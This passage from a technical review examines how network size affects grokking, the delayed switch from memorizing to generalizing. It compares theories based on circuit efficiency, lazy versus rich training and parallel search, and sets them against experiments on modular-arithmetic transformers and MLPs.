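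The context-length experiments support this inference indirectly. Doubling *N* doubles *t_ICL* but leaves the memorization time unchanged, so it changes the ratio of the two times as much as halving the memorization time would. The threshold rose about 2.7-fold with each doubling of *N* (a measured exponent of 1.41).

Whether a larger block would memorize twice as fast is less certain. In Song and Ye's transformers, extra parameters hardly sped up memorization once the model had much more capacity than the data needed, and the feedforward block here would be only about 4% full at 10,000 items. If their formula applied to this block, even unlimited growth would cut memorization time by a factor of only about 1.6. The formula may not apply, since it comes from a different architecture and training method, but it is a reason to measure the speed-up before relying on the factor of 2.7.

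### What could cancel or reverse the prediction

In the model, if a larger network memorizes *m* times faster and its attention head generalizes *g* times faster, the threshold is multiplied by (*m*/*g*)^1.43. The table applies this formula, with invented speed-ups, to a network whose original threshold is 10,000 items.

| Memorization speed-up | Generalization speed-up | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
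| 2 | 1 | 27,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 5,600 |
| 1 | 2 | 3,700 |

A larger attention circuit that also learns faster could therefore cancel the effect of a larger feedforward block, or reverse it so that the network generalizes from less varied data. The equations don't show whether this happens, because they describe the attention head with only two numbers regardless of its width. For example, a wider head could change *t_ICL* through its starting weights, since raising β₀ by 0.7 halves *t_ICL*.

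An early experiment on whole transformers gave mixed results. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a transformer with four layers and a width of 64, and between 16,384 and 32,768 for one with eight layers and a width of 128. Widening the smaller network raised its threshold, but widening the larger one had no effect. Widening a network changed its attention and feedforward parts together, so the two speed-ups may have cancelled in the larger network, but Raventós and colleagues did not measure them separately.

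Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. When they widened the feedforward blocks, memorization won at higher data diversity, the direction the competition model predicts. Reddy is a coauthor, and one of the paper's three tasks is based on his earlier work with Nguyen.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the result differently. They model training as a trade-off between how well a solution fits the data and how complex it is. Memorizing many tasks takes a more complex solution than learning the general method, and in their fits the penalty on complexity falls as the feedforward blocks get wider. Their explanation and one based purely on storage both predict a higher threshold in wider models, the latter because a wider block can hold more, so measuring only the threshold at different widths can't distinguish them.

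A better test is to change the speed of memorization without changing the network's size. Gibson and colleagues did this by feeding the identity of the current task directly into a feedforward block. Memorization became faster, and the speed threshold rose about tenfold. They later found evidence for separate speed and storage thresholds.

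## Theory: weight decay, feature learning and width

Competition between additive circuits does not fully explain grokking, because a network still switches to the general rule when it has almost no training error left. Some theories of this late switch predict that a larger network generalizes later or never, while others predict that it generalizes sooner.

### Weight decay and the cost of storing examples

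*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* attributes the switch to weight decay. With weight decay, training minimizes the sum

cross-entropy + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖²,

where cross-entropy is the average of −log *p* over the training examples, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every training answer is correct, raising the scores of the correct answers, known as logits, still lowers the cross-entropy. Larger logits require larger weights, though, which increase the penalty.

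Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. When a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit both fit the training data, strengthening the more efficient one and shrinking the other lowers the sum of the training loss and the weight decay penalty.

They tested this reasoning in a simulation with two lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and the other only on the training inputs. Training could change only how strongly each table contributed to the output. When the generalizing table was more efficient but slower to strengthen, test error fell late, as in grokking. When both tables strengthened at the same speed, the delay disappeared, and when the generalizing table was less efficient, test error never fell. In this model, efficiency determines which solution the network reaches, and the difference in speed causes the delay.

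A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows because it must store each extra example, whereas a circuit that implements the rule already handles new examples. The two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Training favors the generalizing circuit when the dataset is larger than this and the memorizing circuit when it is smaller.

Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels to get pure memorization, and others on large datasets to get the general method. At equal logits, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the generalizing networks did not. The theory also predicts that a network which has already generalized will return to memorizing if training continues on too small a subset of the data, and this happened. The subset size at which test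 accuracy collapsed was almost the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, which the theory also predicts because λ multiplies the weight penalty on both circuits equally.

### Where model size could enter

This argument does not involve parameter count. The weight decay penalty depends on how large the weights are, so a million weights close to zero add almost nothing to it. Model size could still matter if it changes the penalty on each circuit.

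As a simplified example, suppose that at a given level of confidence the generalizing circuit needs a squared norm of *G*, and the memorizing circuit needs a squared norm of *c* per training example. The critical dataset size is then *G*/*c*, or 1,000 examples if *G* = 2,000 and *c* = 2. If widening the network halves only *c*, the critical size rises to 2,000. If it halves only *G*, the critical size falls to 500, and if it halves both, the critical size stays the same.

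In a plain network, widening can't raise the minimum weight-decay penalty for either memorizing or generalizing, because setting the extra units to zero recovers the narrower network. The direction of the size effect depends on which penalty falls more, and the theory alone doesn't determine this. Huang and colleagues later extended the theory to cover model size. Size could also change how fast the network learns each circuit, which would alter the delay before generalization without changing the critical dataset size.

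If the critical dataset size changed with the strength of weight decay, that would count against the theory. A more serious problem is that grokking also occurs without weight decay, as in the original million-step run. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker bias toward efficient circuits. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still calls the causal link between weight size and delayed generalization unclear.

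### Fitting first with fixed features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) give a direct counterexample in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm increased, so a shift towards smaller weights can't have caused the switch to generalization.

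Their explanation depends on how far the weights move during training. For small movements, the network's output is close to

*f*(*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · (*w* − *w*₀),

where *w*₀ is the starting value of the weights. The gradient ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) acts as a fixed list of features of the input, one for each weight, and training only chooses how to combine them. This is lazy training. In rich training the weights move far enough to change the features themselves. Kumar and colleagues propose that a grokking network first fits the training data with its initial features and later learns the features that the rule requires.

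Multiplying the network's output by a constant, α, controls how lazy training is. If α is 1,000, the weights need to move only a thousandth as far to change the output by the same amount, so the network can fit the data before its features have changed much. Dividing the learning rate by α² keeps the initial speed of fitting the same.

In their main example, the network receives *D* random numbers and must output half the square of a weighted sum of them, without being given the weights. Each hidden unit applies the function *h* + (ε/2)*h*² to its own weighted sum *h*, so ε controls how well the initial features suit a quadratic task. A lazy network needs on the order of *D*²/(2ε) examples, whereas a network that learns features needs a number closer to *D*. With *D* = 100 and ε = 0.5, those figures are about 10,000 and a few hundred, ignoring constant factors. Grokking is possible when the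 number of examples falls between the two, where the initial features can't generalize but better features can.

The training curves fit this account. The network first moved toward a linear fit to the data, and its test error rose. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the hidden weights began to align with the hidden direction and test error fell. Increasing α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. Poorer initial features also lengthened the delay but led to lower final test error, because the network had to learn better ones.

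Changing α alone also removed grokking on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. The transformer result is relevant to a disagreement with Varma and colleagues, who expected something other than large initial weights to cause slow generalization on such tasks. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) produced a similar continuous change by scaling the initial weights while keeping the data, architecture and regularization the same. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats the ratio of the initial weights to the target values as the controlling quantity, and grokking as a special case of poor initialization.

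According to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), weight decay can still start or speed up the transition from the lazy solution to the rich one. The paper describes a fast phase that reaches the lazy solution, then a much slower drift towards the rich one. On that view, Kumar and colleagues explain why the first phase ends in memorization, and Varma and colleagues describe one cause of the second.

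### How widening changes laziness

Under common ways of setting the initial weights, widening a network makes it lazier. A two-layer network shows why. Suppose its output is

*f*(*x*) = (1/√*m*) × Σ *aᵢ* σ(*wᵢ* · *x*),

where *m* is the width, σ is the function that each unit applies, and the *aᵢ* and *wᵢ* start at a size that does not depend on *m*. The factor 1/√*m* keeps the random initial output from growing with width. If every unit changes its contribution by δ in a useful direction, the changes add up to *m* × δ/√*m* = δ√*m*. To change the output by 1, each unit therefore has to move by only about 1/√*m*. That is 0.1 at a width of 100 and 0.01 at a width of 10,000.

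A very wide network of this kind can fit its training data with features that have barely changed. Kumar and colleagues write the output as an average over units multiplied by a laziness parameter, α. Under the same scaling, α equals √*m*, so quadrupling the width doubles α. If the initial features suit the task poorly, widening the network can lengthen the delay before it generalizes. In the infinite-width limit, the features never change and the network may not generalize at all.

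Dividing by *m* instead of √*m*, which is called mean-field scaling, removes this effect. The changes then add up to δ, and each unit has to move by about 1 at any width. The gradient for each unit's weights now shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*, so the learning rate must grow in proportion to width to keep the speed of feature learning roughly constant. With a fixed learning rate, a network ten times wider would need about ten times as many steps to move its features equally far.

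Widening a network without changing the initialization rule or learning rate may therefore change both its storage capacity and its laziness. Comparing widths under a rule that holds feature movement constant would separate the two. If laziness causes the width effect, most of that effect should disappear. If wider networks still generalized later, storage capacity or memorization speed would be a better explanation.

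This calculation applies most directly to plain gradient descent. Most of the transformer experiments instead use adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. Kumar and colleagues note that the dynamics of grokking under these optimizers are still poorly understood.

### The limits of fixed features on modular addition

The polynomial task was chosen to be hard for a lazy network. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Why Do You Grok?* that modular addition is also hard for one. They analysed two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs.

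The proof uses the fact that the network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols. Shuffling the symbols gives a task that is exactly as hard for the untrained network as the original. A method whose features are fixed before training would have to fit every shuffled version equally well, and there are too many for it to do so. Unless such a method trains on at least a constant fraction of all pairs, its expected squared error is at least half that of always answering zero. This bound does not depend on width, so making a lazy network wider does not help it generalize.

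Width helps a lazy network memorize. In one version of the task, the network receives two numbers and a proposed sum and must report whether the sum is right. A network of width *h* has 3*ph* parameters, where *p* is the modulus. With fixed features, it can't fit every possible labelling of *n* examples if it has fewer parameters than examples (*h* < *n*/(3*p*)). A width larger than this threshold by a constant and a logarithmic factor is enough to fit any consistent labels. Widening a lazy network can therefore take it from fitting neither the training set nor the test set to fitting only the training set.

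Once the network learns features, it can generalize from far less data. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a network can learn to add two numbers modulo *p* from about *p*^(5/3) of the *p*² possible pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms. This share shrinks as *p*^(−1/3), so it halves when *p* is eight times larger. The guarantee covers networks with width proportional to *p* that fit the training data by a wide margin relative to their largest weight.

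In their construction, a wider network can also implement the rule with several copies of the same units, each with smaller weights. Eight copies halve the largest weight but double the sum of squared weights, so copying reduces a penalty on the largest weight but increases the penalty from ordinary weight decay. In their bound for the version with proposed sums, the smaller weights cancel the effect of the extra units, so the amount of data needed does not depend on width.

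In experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues, the features changed very little until the networks had fitted the training data, and then changed greatly. Smaller initial weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy, though both then rose more slowly. The theoretical limit on fixed features applies to squared error, but a network with a large squared error can still rank the correct answer first. They left open whether an equivalent limit holds for accuracy.

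### More units, more chances to find the rule

Width has the opposite effect when the hard part is finding the relevant inputs. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studies sparse parity, in which only *k* of the *n* inputs matter and the label depends on whether an even or odd number of those *k* are switched on. The toy task from Pearce and colleagues, with three relevant digits among thirty, is an example. There are 4,060 possible sets of three digits, and knowing only one or two of the relevant digits reveals nothing about the label.

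Edelman and colleagues derived a limit that combines four resources. If training uses gradients with errors of size τ, then for at least one choice of the relevant inputs

chance of learning anything about the rule ≤ 2*rT* / (τ² × C(*n*, *k*)),

where *r* is the number of parameters, *T* is the number of updates and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible sets of inputs. About 1/τ² examples are enough to reach that precision. A shortage of data can in principle be offset by a larger network, longer training or more attempts. The formula is only an upper limit, so it does not guarantee that adding parameters will help.

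They then proved that width can replace data in a specific kind of network, where each hidden unit starts with connections to *s* random inputs. When *s* is small, few units are connected to all *k* relevant inputs, but those that are need fewer examples to single them out. The required width is proportional to (*n*/*s*)^*k*, and the required data to *s*^(*k*−1). For *k* = 4, reducing *s* to a fifth of its value means the network must be 625 times wider but needs 125 times less data.

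A wide network in effect searches from many starting points at once. If one unit in 10,000 starts in a favorable position, a network with 1,000 units has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 units and nearly 100% with 100,000.

Edelman and colleagues trained about 200,000 networks with widths from 10 to 100,000 on datasets of 100 to one million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed less data and converged in fewer steps, though not necessarily with less computation. They grokked mainly when the dataset was barely large enough. Adding data sometimes made narrower networks less likely to succeed, but this effect disappeared at larger widths. The proofs cover only sparse initialization, but ordinary dense initialization gave qualitatively similar results.

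This result limits the argument about laziness. A network with fixed features would need on the order of *n*^*k* examples at any width, so extra units can help only if they learn. The networks in these experiments evidently still learned features at a width of 100,000. Parallel search probably matters less for a rule that needs many units to cooperate, since one favorable unit is then not enough. It would be evidence against the parallel search explanation if wider networks failed more often than narrower ones to find sparse rules under settings that preserve feature learning.

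### Wider networks that overfit later

The theories of grokking assume that memorization comes first. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) analyses a case with the order reversed. The labels depend on one hidden direction in the input, with random noise added to the labels. A network trained without weight decay can first learn the direction, which generalizes, and later fit the noise, which requires memorization.

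The output of their network is

*f*(*x*) = (1/*m*) × Σ *aᵢ* σ(*wᵢ* · *x*),

and under mean-field scaling every output weight *aᵢ* starts at the same constant, whatever the width. Montanari and Urbani used methods from statistical physics to calculate how training proceeds in very large networks. They found that feature learning takes a time that does not grow with *m*. During this phase training error and test error fall together. Overfitting begins only after a time of order *m*. The network then fits the noise and its test error rises, partly because its hidden units turn away from the direction they had learned.

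The delay occurs because the output weights have to grow, on average, from about 1 to about √*m* to fit noise. When the labels are pure noise, this average grows roughly as *t*/√*m* after an early phase, where *t* is training time. In a network 100 times wider, the output weights have to become ten times as large and grow at a tenth of the rate, so fitting the noise takes 100 times as long. Simulations of real two-layer networks trained on pure noise agreed closely with the calculated curves.

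The proportionality to *m* comes from an approximate calculation. Montanari and Urbani also proved a weaker result, that the gap between training and test error stays small for times well below *m*^(1/4). This shows that overfitting starts later as width grows, but making a network 16 times wider only about doubles the guaranteed time, compared with a 16-fold increase in the approximate calculation.

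Their time unit already includes the adjustment of learning rate to width, so it is not a count of steps at a fixed learning rate. The comparison keeps *n*/(*md*) constant, where *n* is the number of examples and *d* is the number of inputs. Doubling the width therefore doubles the dataset, which gives the wider network more to memorize as well as more capacity to store it. So the result does not show that widening a network delays overfitting on a fixed dataset.

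The size of the initial output weights also matters. If it is proportional to √*m*, the network is lazy at first. It quickly finds the best linear approximation to the rule, and then its hidden weights move in directions unrelated to the rule. Training error continues to fall but test error does not. If the initial output weights are also large enough, the network fits the noise in a time that does not grow with width. Song and Ye's formula likewise gives a constant time at a fixed capacity fraction, although it comes from transformers trained with a different optimizer.

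The hidden direction in this task is easy to find because even a linear fit gives some information about it, whereas in sparse parity a linear fit gives no information about which inputs matter. This difference may explain why generalization time is roughly independent of width in Montanari and Urbani's calculation but falls with width in the experiments by Edelman and colleagues. If wider networks did not overfit later than narrower ones, with mean-field scaling and the same amount of data per parameter, that would contradict the calculation.

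The table gives the prediction of each model for a larger network. "Open" means that the model does not determine the effect.

| Model | Memorization time | Generalization time | Net effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency (Varma and colleagues) | Open | Open | Critical dataset size rises if storing examples becomes cheaper relative to the rule, and falls if the rule becomes cheaper |
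| Lazy-to-rich transition with 1/√*m* scaling (Kumar and colleagues) | Roughly constant once the network is wide enough to fit the data | Longer, and unlimited if features stop changing | Longer delay, or no generalization when the initial features suit the task poorly |
| Lazy-to-rich transition with scaling that preserves feature learning | Open | Roughly constant | Little effect through laziness; storage may still matter |
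| Parallel search (Edelman and colleagues) | Open | Shorter in steps | Success is more likely and needs less data |
| Separate times for learning and overfitting (Montanari and Urbani) | Longer, about in proportion to width | Roughly constant | Longer period of good generalization before overfitting, if data grow with width |

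## Experiments: where grokking begins as parameter count grows

The theories don't settle whether a larger network should generalize sooner or later. Two studies from 2026 trained networks of different sizes on modular arithmetic and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Song and Ye conclude that parameter count largely determines whether there is any delay between memorization and generalization. Kataria concludes that width matters little compared with the amount of training data and the strength of weight decay. Much of the conflict arises because the studies measure different outcomes over different size ranges.

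### Small transformers generalize without a delay

Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on half of the division table for each of the ten primes between 90 and 140. The networks ranged in width from 10 to 1,000, though Song and Ye used the narrowest only to measure storage. They kept the other settings fixed and trained each combination of width and prime with ten random seeds.

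The delay is measured from 99% accuracy on the training half to 98% on the held-out half, and counts as zero if the network reaches the held-out threshold first. Grokking begins at the smallest network size for which all ten runs have a positive delay, so a size counts as generalizing immediately if even one run has no delay.

The narrowest networks fit neither half of the table. Somewhat wider ones fit both halves at about the same time, and even wider ones fit the training half first. The middle group includes networks that appear too small to store their training answers. For modulus 113, the threshold for storing them is a width of about 38. In a separate set of 400 runs at this modulus, with five strengths of weight decay, Song and Ye trained 100 networks with widths of 20 to 32, and 88 reached 99% accuracy on held-out examples, as did all 300 networks with widths of 40 or more. The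 threshold comes from networks with a weight decay of 1.0, and weaker weight decay might let a network store more, but the narrowest networks would need about three times their estimated capacity to store their training answers.

Grokking delays are short near the model size where they first appear. At modulus 113, the shortest delay among ten runs was two epochs at a width of 62 (about 138,000 parameters) and three at a width of 64. One epoch here is 13 weight updates. At modulus 139 and a width of 220, the shortest delay was 12 epochs on one type of processor and 8 on another. All these delays are far shorter than the million-step run without weight decay that Power and colleagues reported.

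The scoring method also makes delays look shorter. Song and Ye measure training accuracy during each epoch with dropout on, but measure held-out accuracy after the epoch with dropout off. A network that has learned the rule can therefore pass the held-out threshold before the training threshold. In one run with modulus 113 and width 128, they measured accuracy on both halves of the data with dropout off, and the network fitted the training half by epoch 55 and generalized by epoch 95.

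### Two learning times and where they cross

To explain where the delay begins, Song and Ye fitted one formula to generalization time and another to memorization time:

*T*(gen) = *A* × *p*^*a* × *P*^(−*b*), with *a* ≈ −0.45 and *b* ≈ 1.11

*T*(mem) = *B* × exp(γ*f*), with *B* ≈ 2.94 and γ ≈ 15.5.

Both times are in epochs, *p* is the modulus, *P* is the parameter count and *f* is the capacity fraction. The memorization formula again comes from random labels, but its constants differ because Song and Ye fitted it only to networks with *f* between 0.22 and 2.75. This formula gives the steeper curve, which levels off near 3 epochs.

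The exponent *b* means that doubling the parameter count divides generalization time by about 2.2. The exponent *a* means that networks need slightly fewer epochs on larger tables. Going from modulus 97 to 139 cuts the number of epochs by about 15%, but each epoch has about twice as many updates, so the network needs about 75% more updates in total.

For modulus 113, the generalization formula reduces to about 9.5 × 10⁷ × *P*^(−1.11). The two formulas then give these times:

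| Parameters | Epochs to memorize random labels | Epochs to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15,000 | 270 |
| 150,000 | 870 | 170 |
| 240,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 500,000 | 16 | 45 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 21 |
| 5,000,000 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Below 240,000 parameters, the network learns the rule before it could have memorized the table. Above that size, memorization is faster and should come first. This crossover size is more than four times the 55,000 parameters needed to store the table.

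The formulas cross again near 5 million parameters, because memorization time levels off while the formula for generalization time keeps falling. Taken literally, this means very large networks should stop grokking. Song and Ye do not regard the second crossing as established, and their measurements give little reason to expect it. At modulus 113, the fitted range ends at about 250,000 parameters, so the last three rows of the table are extrapolations.

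The measured times in that region are longer than the formulas give. A network of width 216, with 1.5 million parameters, took 17 epochs to memorize random labels, compared with about 5 from the formula. The width-128 run that generalized by epoch 95 should have done so by about epoch 40. At modulus 149, networks of width 1,000, with about 32 million parameters, still had an average delay of 36 epochs, although at least one run had none. Training slowed on both halves of the table at large widths. Song and Ye used the same learning rate at every width, so these runs can't show whether size itself would eventually remove the delay.

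### How well the crossing predicts the onset

The main test uses the measured learning times, averaged over the runs that finished, rather than the fitted formulas. For each of the ten primes, Song and Ye found the model size where the measured curves cross and compared it with the size where every run first shows a delay. The rank correlation was 0.988, so the two sizes put the primes in almost the same order.

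Both sizes grow with the prime, so a high correlation between them is easy to obtain. Song and Ye therefore tested whether the crossing improves on simpler predictors. Adding the crossing to a regression that already included the prime significantly improved the fit, as did adding it to a regression that included the storage threshold.

The onset also grows faster with the modulus than a pure storage account predicts. It increases roughly as *p*^3.15, whereas the storage threshold increases roughly as *p*^2.2. Between moduli 97 and 139, the onset grows about 3.1-fold and the number of bits in the training answers only about 2.2-fold. If grokking began whenever the data filled some fixed share of the network's capacity, both would grow by the same factor. The mismatch would remain even if the capacity limit were lowered by a fixed fraction to account for how slowly networks just above the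 storage threshold memorize.

The crossing predicts the exact size at which grokking begins less accurately. Grokking typically begins at a size about 32% below the measured crossing, and Song and Ye's statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the two sizes are equal. The fitted formulas do worse, with grokking typically beginning about 46% below the crossing they predict. At modulus 113, the formulas cross at 240,000 parameters, but all ten networks with 138,000 parameters already had a delay.

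Song and Ye do not have an explanation for this offset. It may arise because random labels exaggerate how much a network must store. At a width of 64, the networks took 814 epochs on average to memorize random labels, but the formula gives only about 180 epochs to generalize on the division table. Training accuracy on the table passed 99% a few epochs earlier, far too early for the networks to have memorized the whole table at the random-label speed. They may have learned part of the rule and stored only the examples it did not yet cover.

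In the random-label runs, Song and Ye also replaced all four input symbols, including the division and equals signs, with random ones, so the two datasets differ in more than their labels. They matched the number of bits to store in each dataset, but the random data may still be harder or easier to fit.

Some of the agreement is built into the method. Generalization time and delay both come from the same curve of held-out accuracy, so a change in that curve shifts the prediction and the outcome together. The result also depends on the accuracy threshold. When Song and Ye measured the delay at 99% held-out accuracy instead of 98%, they could identify the onset for nine of the ten primes, and it was typically 51% below the crossing.

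### Larger tables and a predicted end to grokking

The two formulas also imply that grokking should disappear for large enough tables. Let *x* = γ*f*, which gets smaller as the network grows. Setting the two learning times equal gives

*x* − *b* ln *x* = *R*(*p*),

where *R*(*p*) collects all the terms that depend on the modulus and decreases as the modulus increases. The left side is U-shaped, with a minimum of about 0.99 at *x* = *b*. For modulus 113, *R* is about 2.15, and the two solutions are *x* = 3.56 (240,000 parameters) and *x* = 0.17 (5 million parameters). As the modulus increases, *R* falls and the solutions move closer together. They meet at *p** = 167.89, at about 1.8 million parameters. Beyond that modulus, the formulas give slower memorization than generalization at every size.

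The uncertainty in *p** is large, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. The meeting point also corresponds to a capacity fraction of 0.07, well below the range Song and Ye used for fitting.

The region of delayed generalization shrinks for larger primes but extends past the limit of 168. Five combinations of width and modulus above that limit had a delay in all ten runs, with three at modulus 173, one at 181 and one at 191. No combination sampled at 193, 197 or 199 had a delay in all ten runs.

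The results for modulus 197 show how much the criterion depends on the number of runs. Song and Ye first tested 18 widths, from about 110,000 to 10 million parameters, and at every width at least one of the ten runs had no delay. They then added a width of 316, where all of the first five runs had a delay but two of the next five did not. By this criterion, grokking would begin at that width if they had stopped at five runs, but it does not with all ten. The delays were only one or two epochs.

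In a further study of eleven primes from 149 to 197, with five runs per combination, the formulas predicted where the measured learning times cross to within a factor of 1.24 for the five primes below the limit. For the six primes above it, the formulas give no crossing, but the measured curves crossed at sizes from about 1.7 million to 12 million parameters. Song and Ye count these six cases as failures of extrapolation. Across the eleven primes, in 77 of 106 cases, the order of the two measured times correctly indicated whether all five runs would have a delay.

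Reducing the training data gave a more successful prediction. With fewer answers to store, memorization should speed up, and grokking should return at modulus 197. Song and Ye tested this with five runs per width:

| Share of the table used for training | Parameters where grokking begins |
|---|---|
| 40% | 760,000 |
| 30% | 210,000 |
| 25% | 110,000 |

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* also reports shorter delays on larger tables. In its experiments, which trained transformers at seven moduli from 53 to 127 with seven seeds each, the average delay fell by 72% over this range. The paper attributes the fall to smaller weights, since their squared norm at memorization dropped from 5,366 to 3,207. Competing learning speeds could also explain it, because a larger table takes up more of a network's capacity and slows memorization. The experiments were not designed to separate the two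 explanations.

### Changing the training settings

The first version of Song and Ye's paper, which they presented at ICML 2026 under a different title, reports that grokking begins close to where the two learning times cross. It also reports that this relationship held within each of six further sets of experiments. The revised version leaves out cases where unfinished runs make the onset or the crossing uncertain, and these experiments now provide much less evidence.

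The table gives the number of usable cases out of all combinations of prime and setting. The last column gives the rank correlation between crossing and onset over those cases.

| What varied | Usable cases | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 19 of 42 | 0.81 |
| Share of data used for training | 14 of 25 | 0.98 |
| Learning rate | 6 of 25 | 1.00 |
| Scale of the initial weights | 5 of 15 | 0.70 |

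Song and Ye also varied depth, where they could use only 2 of 25 cases.

The offset between onset and crossing changes with the settings. With a weight decay of 0.3, the onset was typically 60% below the crossing, and with 0.01 it was 78% below. Anyone using the crossing to predict where grokking begins would have to remeasure this offset for each new setting.

Changing the task had a similar effect. For addition and multiplication, Song and Ye could identify the onset and the crossing for all five primes they tested. The primes fell in much the same order by onset as by crossing, but the onset was about 60% below the crossing. When each task was pooled with the single usable division case, the crossing did not predict the onset detectably better than the storage threshold did. The evidence that speed matters beyond storage therefore comes mainly from division at one group of settings, with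 some support from the experiments that varied the share of data used for training.

Like the memorization formula, the generalization formula has no derivation. Song and Ye have to measure generalization time for every new architecture or task, and their theoretical model does not explain why *b* is about 1.11. They kept dropout and the number of attention heads fixed. Their code also assigned position zero to every symbol, so the networks had no working positional encoding, which usually gives a transformer the order of its inputs. The transformers could still distinguish earlier symbols from later ones, but a network with working positional encoding might learn at a different speed.

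### Kataria's scaling law for generalization time

Kataria's network has no attention. It looks up a list of trainable numbers for each of the two inputs and passes them through two hidden layers. Besides width, the 384 configurations vary the task (addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97) and take four values each of training share, learning rate and weight decay. From the 297 runs that reached 95% accuracy on held-out examples, Kataria fitted

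*T*(gen) ∝ *H*^(−0.27) × *D*^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64),

where *H* is the width, *D* is the share of the table used for training, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The formula accounts for 73% of the variance in the logarithm of generalization time.

The exponents describe what happens when each setting changes by the same factor. Since the settings covered very different ranges, it also helps to calculate the speed-up from the lowest tested value to the highest:

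| Setting | Range | Speed-up across the range |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 128 to 512 | 1.5 times |
| Share of data used for training | 0.3 to 0.97 | 11 times |
| Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.03 | 5.5 times |
| Weight decay | 0.1 to 3.0 | 9 times |

Width has the smallest effect on either measure. Kataria concludes that adding data is the more efficient way to speed up generalization, since using 41% more of the table halves the number of steps. However, Kataria's estimate of computation leaves out the number of examples, and every step in these experiments processes the whole training set. Doubling the data cuts the number of steps to about a quarter but doubles the computation per step, so total computation falls by about half.

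The width exponent is the least certain of the four and changes with the accuracy threshold. It weakens from −0.27 to −0.19 at 99%, the threshold that Song and Ye use.

Differences between random seeds can be larger than the effect of width. Kataria ran ten configurations with five seeds each and found a typical variation of 8%. Kataria reports a maximum of 18% in the text, but the table includes a fast-learning configuration with a variation of 68%, in which one of the five runs never generalized. Doubling the width reduces generalization time by only about 17%. Averaging over hundreds of runs can detect an effect this small, but its size remains uncertain.

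Fitting only the successful runs could also distort the exponents. The 59 completed runs that did not generalize in time include the slowest cases, and leaving them out hides any tendency for narrow or wide networks to fail more often. Kataria checked this with a survival model, which treats each of these runs as needing at least 150,000 steps to generalize. All four effects kept the same direction. The weight decay needed for reliable generalization was also similar at all three widths.

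The effect of width depends on the other settings. In an extended fit, the interaction between width and learning rate has a coefficient of +0.35. Because the formula predicts the logarithm of learning time, the positive sign means that the gain from a higher learning rate shrinks as width grows, and the gain from width shrinks as the learning rate grows. Kataria interprets the coefficient the opposite way, as wider networks gaining more from a higher learning rate. The interaction between width and weight decay has a coefficient of −0.23, which means that width helps more when weight decay is strong. The exponent of −0.27 is therefore an average over settings where width may help by quite different amounts.

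Kataria argues that width has little effect because weight decay determines the timing of generalization by shrinking the weights after memorization. In 14 runs with a substantial delay, the weight norm at generalization was typically 42% of its value at memorization. Both studies use the optimizer AdamW, in which weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. With a learning rate η of 0.001 and a weight decay λ of 1.0, weight decay alone would take about 870 steps to shrink the weights to 42%, regardless of the network's width.

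Shrinkage can't be the full explanation. If it alone determined the generalization time, doubling either the learning rate or the weight decay would halve that time, and both exponents would be −1. Kataria's exponents are −0.50 and −0.64. Song and Ye measured an exponent of −0.51 for weight decay in their transformers and rejected pure shrinkage for the same reason.

### Comparing the two studies

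In both studies, larger networks generalize in fewer steps, but the size of the effect differs. Kataria's networks range from about 100,000 parameters at the smallest width to 960,000 at the largest, so an exponent of −0.27 for width means that each doubling of the parameter count speeds up generalization by a factor of about 1.1. Song and Ye's formula gives a factor of 2.2.

| | Song and Ye | Kataria |
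|---|---|---|
| Network | Two-layer transformer | Two hidden layers, no attention |
| Parameters in the fitted range | About 20,000 to 250,000 at modulus 113 | About 100,000 to 960,000 |
| Runs per configuration | 10 | Mostly 1 |
| Generalization time when parameters double | 2.2 times shorter | 1.1 times shorter |
| Total computation when width doubles | Slightly less | 3.3 times more |
| Test of where the delay begins | Yes | No |

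The difference in size range probably explains part of the gap. Song and Ye's formula describes networks whose capacity is small or moderate relative to the data. At modulus 97, with half the table used for training, the fitted range ends near 180,000 parameters, and only the narrowest of Kataria's three networks is that small. Extra parameters may speed up learning much more when a network's capacity is small relative to the data than when it is large.

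Song and Ye also found that generalization time fell only slightly as transformers got wider. In single runs at widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512, it fell as width to the power −0.12, an even weaker effect than Kataria found. The exponent is only a rough description because the four times did not fall steadily. Song and Ye also trained a plain two-layer network on modular subtraction at widths from 128 to 2,048 and again found only a weak dependence on width.

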